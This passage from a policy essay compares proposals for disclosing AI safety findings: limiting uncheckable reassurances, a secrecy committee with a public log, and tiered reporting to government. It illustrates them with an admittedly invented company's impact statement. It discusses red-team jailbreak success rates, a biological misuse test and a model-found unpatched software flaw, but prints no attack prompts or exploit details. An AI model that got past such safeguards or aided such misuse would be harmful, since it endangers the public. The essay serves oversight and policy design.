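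Vishwarupe and colleagues call the treatment of restricted claims "right-scaling." In their invented example, a developer reports seeing no escalation in incidents over 90 days of monitoring. If nobody else can examine the data, the developer may mention this as context but cannot use it to argue that the model is safe to release. This gives companies a good incentive to allow some review, because a company that refuses all review gives up its strongest reassurances.

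The same rule would work badly for warnings. Most people could not check the December statement about cryptography, but treating it as mere background would be foolish. Someone who ignores a true warning may lose all their secrets, which is worse than moving to better encryption earlier than necessary because of a false one. A law that borrowed this idea should discount reassurances that nobody can check, but should not discount warnings in the same way.

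In the first stage, most authors would spend only a few minutes establishing that the rule did not apply, and the others might spend several hours on their list of claims. The panel would need far more resources, including secure computers and legal agreements that NeurIPS does not have, so Vishwarupe and colleagues would begin with at most five papers per conference cycle. That is very few, given that twelve leading companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025.

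The scheme would also be slow. NeurIPS meets once a year, so the panel would often finish after a company had released the model, and sometimes after it had released the next one.

To limit abuse, reviewers could reject secrecy claims they found unjustified, and the conference could reject papers whose authors made such claims in bad faith. But a company can avoid this process by publishing on its own website. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies want the prestige of peer review. That is true of much corporate research, but a company does not need a conference's approval to launch a product.

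### A committee for disputed secrets

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, July 2026) proposes a broader code for researchers, companies, funders and journals, with four levels of disclosure and a procedure for deciding how to handle information hazards. The code is meant to make research claims easier for outsiders to inspect and dispute, not to certify any model as safe.

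A pilot study by Navaie suggests why such a code might help. None of the ten AI alignment papers in the study cited an independent check of its central claim, although nine discussed their limitations in some depth. Ten papers scored by one person are weak evidence about a whole field, and a larger study is under way.

The procedure for hazardous information involves a committee, a five-part template, a public log, a review date and a right of appeal. The log may be the most useful part for outsiders, because it would show how often a committee had approved secrecy and for what kinds of reason. California does not require anyone to count the redactions in AI developers' reports. With a log, if one company withheld information ten times as often as another, people could ask why.

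A review date makes someone reconsider later whether a finding should stay secret, much as the expiry rule for chemical secrecy claims does. An appeal matters most if people other than the original researcher can bring one. A researcher who wants to publish already has a reason to object to secrecy, but a reader who suspects a cover-up needs the log to find out that something was withheld.

The cost of paying members seems manageable. If five members each spent three hours on each of 40 findings a year, they would work 600 hours in total, about a third of one person's working year. Finding members with the right expertise and no ties to the company would be harder.

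A committee that meets monthly would be too slow for an urgent software flaw. It could let a company withhold a finding immediately for, say, 14 days and then require a decision. Without that deadline, companies could keep findings secret indefinitely by never completing the paperwork.

Companies could also fill in the template with stock phrases, and a tired committee could automatically renew secrecy in every case. Attackers could use the log to find unfixed weaknesses in named models, so the committee could leave out a model's name until the company had fixed the problem.

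### Different reports for different readers

The idea of matching the amount of detail to the reader dates back to at least 2024, when Noam Kolt and colleagues published *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*. They proposed that developers report safety-critical information to government, industry and civil society, and share the most sensitive details with the fewest people. For example, a government might learn that a model can help with a biological weapon, while other developers learn only which kind of safeguard failed.

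The companies handled the cryptography findings similarly. The US government learned about them early, Cloudflare and perhaps others got a briefing, and the public got a few paragraphs.

This is the fastest of the three approaches because a company can call an official the day it finds something. It is also easy for the company, which has to write a report but does not have to wait for a panel. The government has a larger burden, since it needs secure systems and staff who understand what they receive.

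The main danger is that the people told first can use the information for themselves. An intelligence agency might exploit a flaw before letting anyone fix it, and a rival developer might learn about an unreleased product. Anyone briefed before the December 2 announcement could also have profited by selling Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography and fell sharply afterward. A law could reduce these risks by requiring a record of who received each report, banning recipients from trading on it, and making companies tell a civilian agency as well as an intelligence one.

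Tiered reporting also gives ordinary people no right to an answer. An AI law could combine it with parts of the other two proposals by using direct reports for the first few days, a committee for any secret that lasts longer, and a limit on the reassurances a company can give without outside review.

### A hypothetical impact statement

Suppose such a law requires a company called Heron to publish a draft impact statement on March 1 for a model it plans to release on May 1. Anyone can comment, and Heron must reply. A regulator reads the confidential annex and can delay the release. An independent committee approves each item Heron keeps secret. The company, the law and all the numbers are invented.

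| Finding | What goes in the annex | Who reads it | When the committee reviews the secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training recipe | The exact mix of data, the filters and the training method | The regulator and its evaluators | After one year, or when Heron withdraws the model |
| Safeguard failure rate | The prompts that got past the safeguards | The regulator and outside security testers | After Heron fixes them, and every six months until then |
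| Biological misuse test | The tasks, the model's answers and the steps where it helped | A few biologists with security clearances | Every two years, with no promise of publication |
| Unpatched software flaw | The name of the software and a working attack | The software's maintainer and a cybersecurity agency | After the repair, or on May 21 at the latest |
| Effect on jobs | Customers' names and staffing plans | The regulator's economists | After one year |

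The public sentence about the training recipe reads, "We trained the model on text and code collected up to last October, removed detailed papers on dangerous viruses, and used a new method to teach it long tasks."

A competitor learns little from this, but a commenter can ask whether Heron removed papers in Chinese and Russian as well as English. Another might point out that a model trained on long tasks needs long safety tests, and ask how many hours the longest one ran. Nobody outside can tell whether the new training method itself encourages bad behavior, so the evaluators would have to check that.

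Heron writes that "trained testers made 2,000 attempts to get dangerous help from the model, and the safeguards failed in 60 of them, or 3%."

That may sound reassuring, but a commenter could point out that attackers try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 3% chance of success, someone who made 50 attempts would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once:

1 − 0.97⁵⁰ = 0.78

The commenter could suggest suspending an account after five suspicious attempts, which would cut the chance to 14%. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from failures and can open new accounts. Heron would have to address those points in its reply and could do so without publishing any of the 60 successful prompts.

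The draft says of its biological misuse test: "We gave 40 people harmless laboratory-planning tasks that require similar skills to dangerous work. Of the 20 who used the model, 9 succeeded, compared with 6 of the 20 who did not. We conclude that the model provides little additional help."

A statistician could object to that conclusion without seeing any of the tasks. The success rates were 45% and 30%, a difference of 15 percentage points. With groups this small, the 95% margin of error is about 30 points either way, so the results are compatible with either no effect or a very large increase in success. The test was too small to show that Heron's model is safe. If Heron repeated it with 200 people, the margin would fall to about 13 points.

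The public could not judge whether the tasks resembled dangerous work. A virologist outside the panel could still send in a list of skills that the tasks should cover, and the cleared biologists could say whether any were missing. This division would have worked less well for the bird flu papers, because their most useful details were the dangerous ones.

For an unpatched software flaw, Heron discloses only this: "The model found a serious flaw in widely used software. We told the maintainer on February 20 and will publish the details after a repair, or by May 21 unless the committee extends the deadline."

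Commenters can compare the dates even though they cannot check the flaw. Heron plans to release the model on May 1, so for almost three weeks its customers might be able to use the model to find the same flaw before anyone has repaired it. A commenter could ask Heron to wait until the repair is ready. If Heron replied that the model will refuse to look for flaws, the commenter could cite Heron's own 3% failure rate.

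The 90 days between February 20 and May 21 are reasonable for a flaw that a maintainer can repair with an update, but would be far too short for a weakness in the mathematics of encryption, because millions of organizations would have to replace their encryption. In that case, the committee could tie its review to how many systems had switched. Officials already have some idea of how far the switch has gone. Whitehouse said post-quantum encryption protects about 70% of Britain's internet traffic.

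Heron predicts, "Within two years, the model will eliminate 16,000 of the country's 200,000 call-center jobs. We assume that employers with 40% of those jobs will adopt it and that each will cut a fifth of its staff."

There is little reason to keep any of this secret except to protect individual customers. A union could argue that adoption will be faster; at 70%, 28,000 jobs would be lost. An economist might reply that cheaper service will increase demand, and a call-center worker could explain that Heron's tests left out angry callers, who take up much of the day. The committee should not accept embarrassment to Heron as a reason to move the prediction to the annex.

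Before Heron publishes the draft, the committee should also check what the five public passages reveal together. It could give them to a security expert who has not seen the annex and ask them to guess its contents, much as Valsorda did with the NSA's advice. If the expert can name the flawed software, Heron should make the sentence vaguer or delay it until the maintainer has released a fix.
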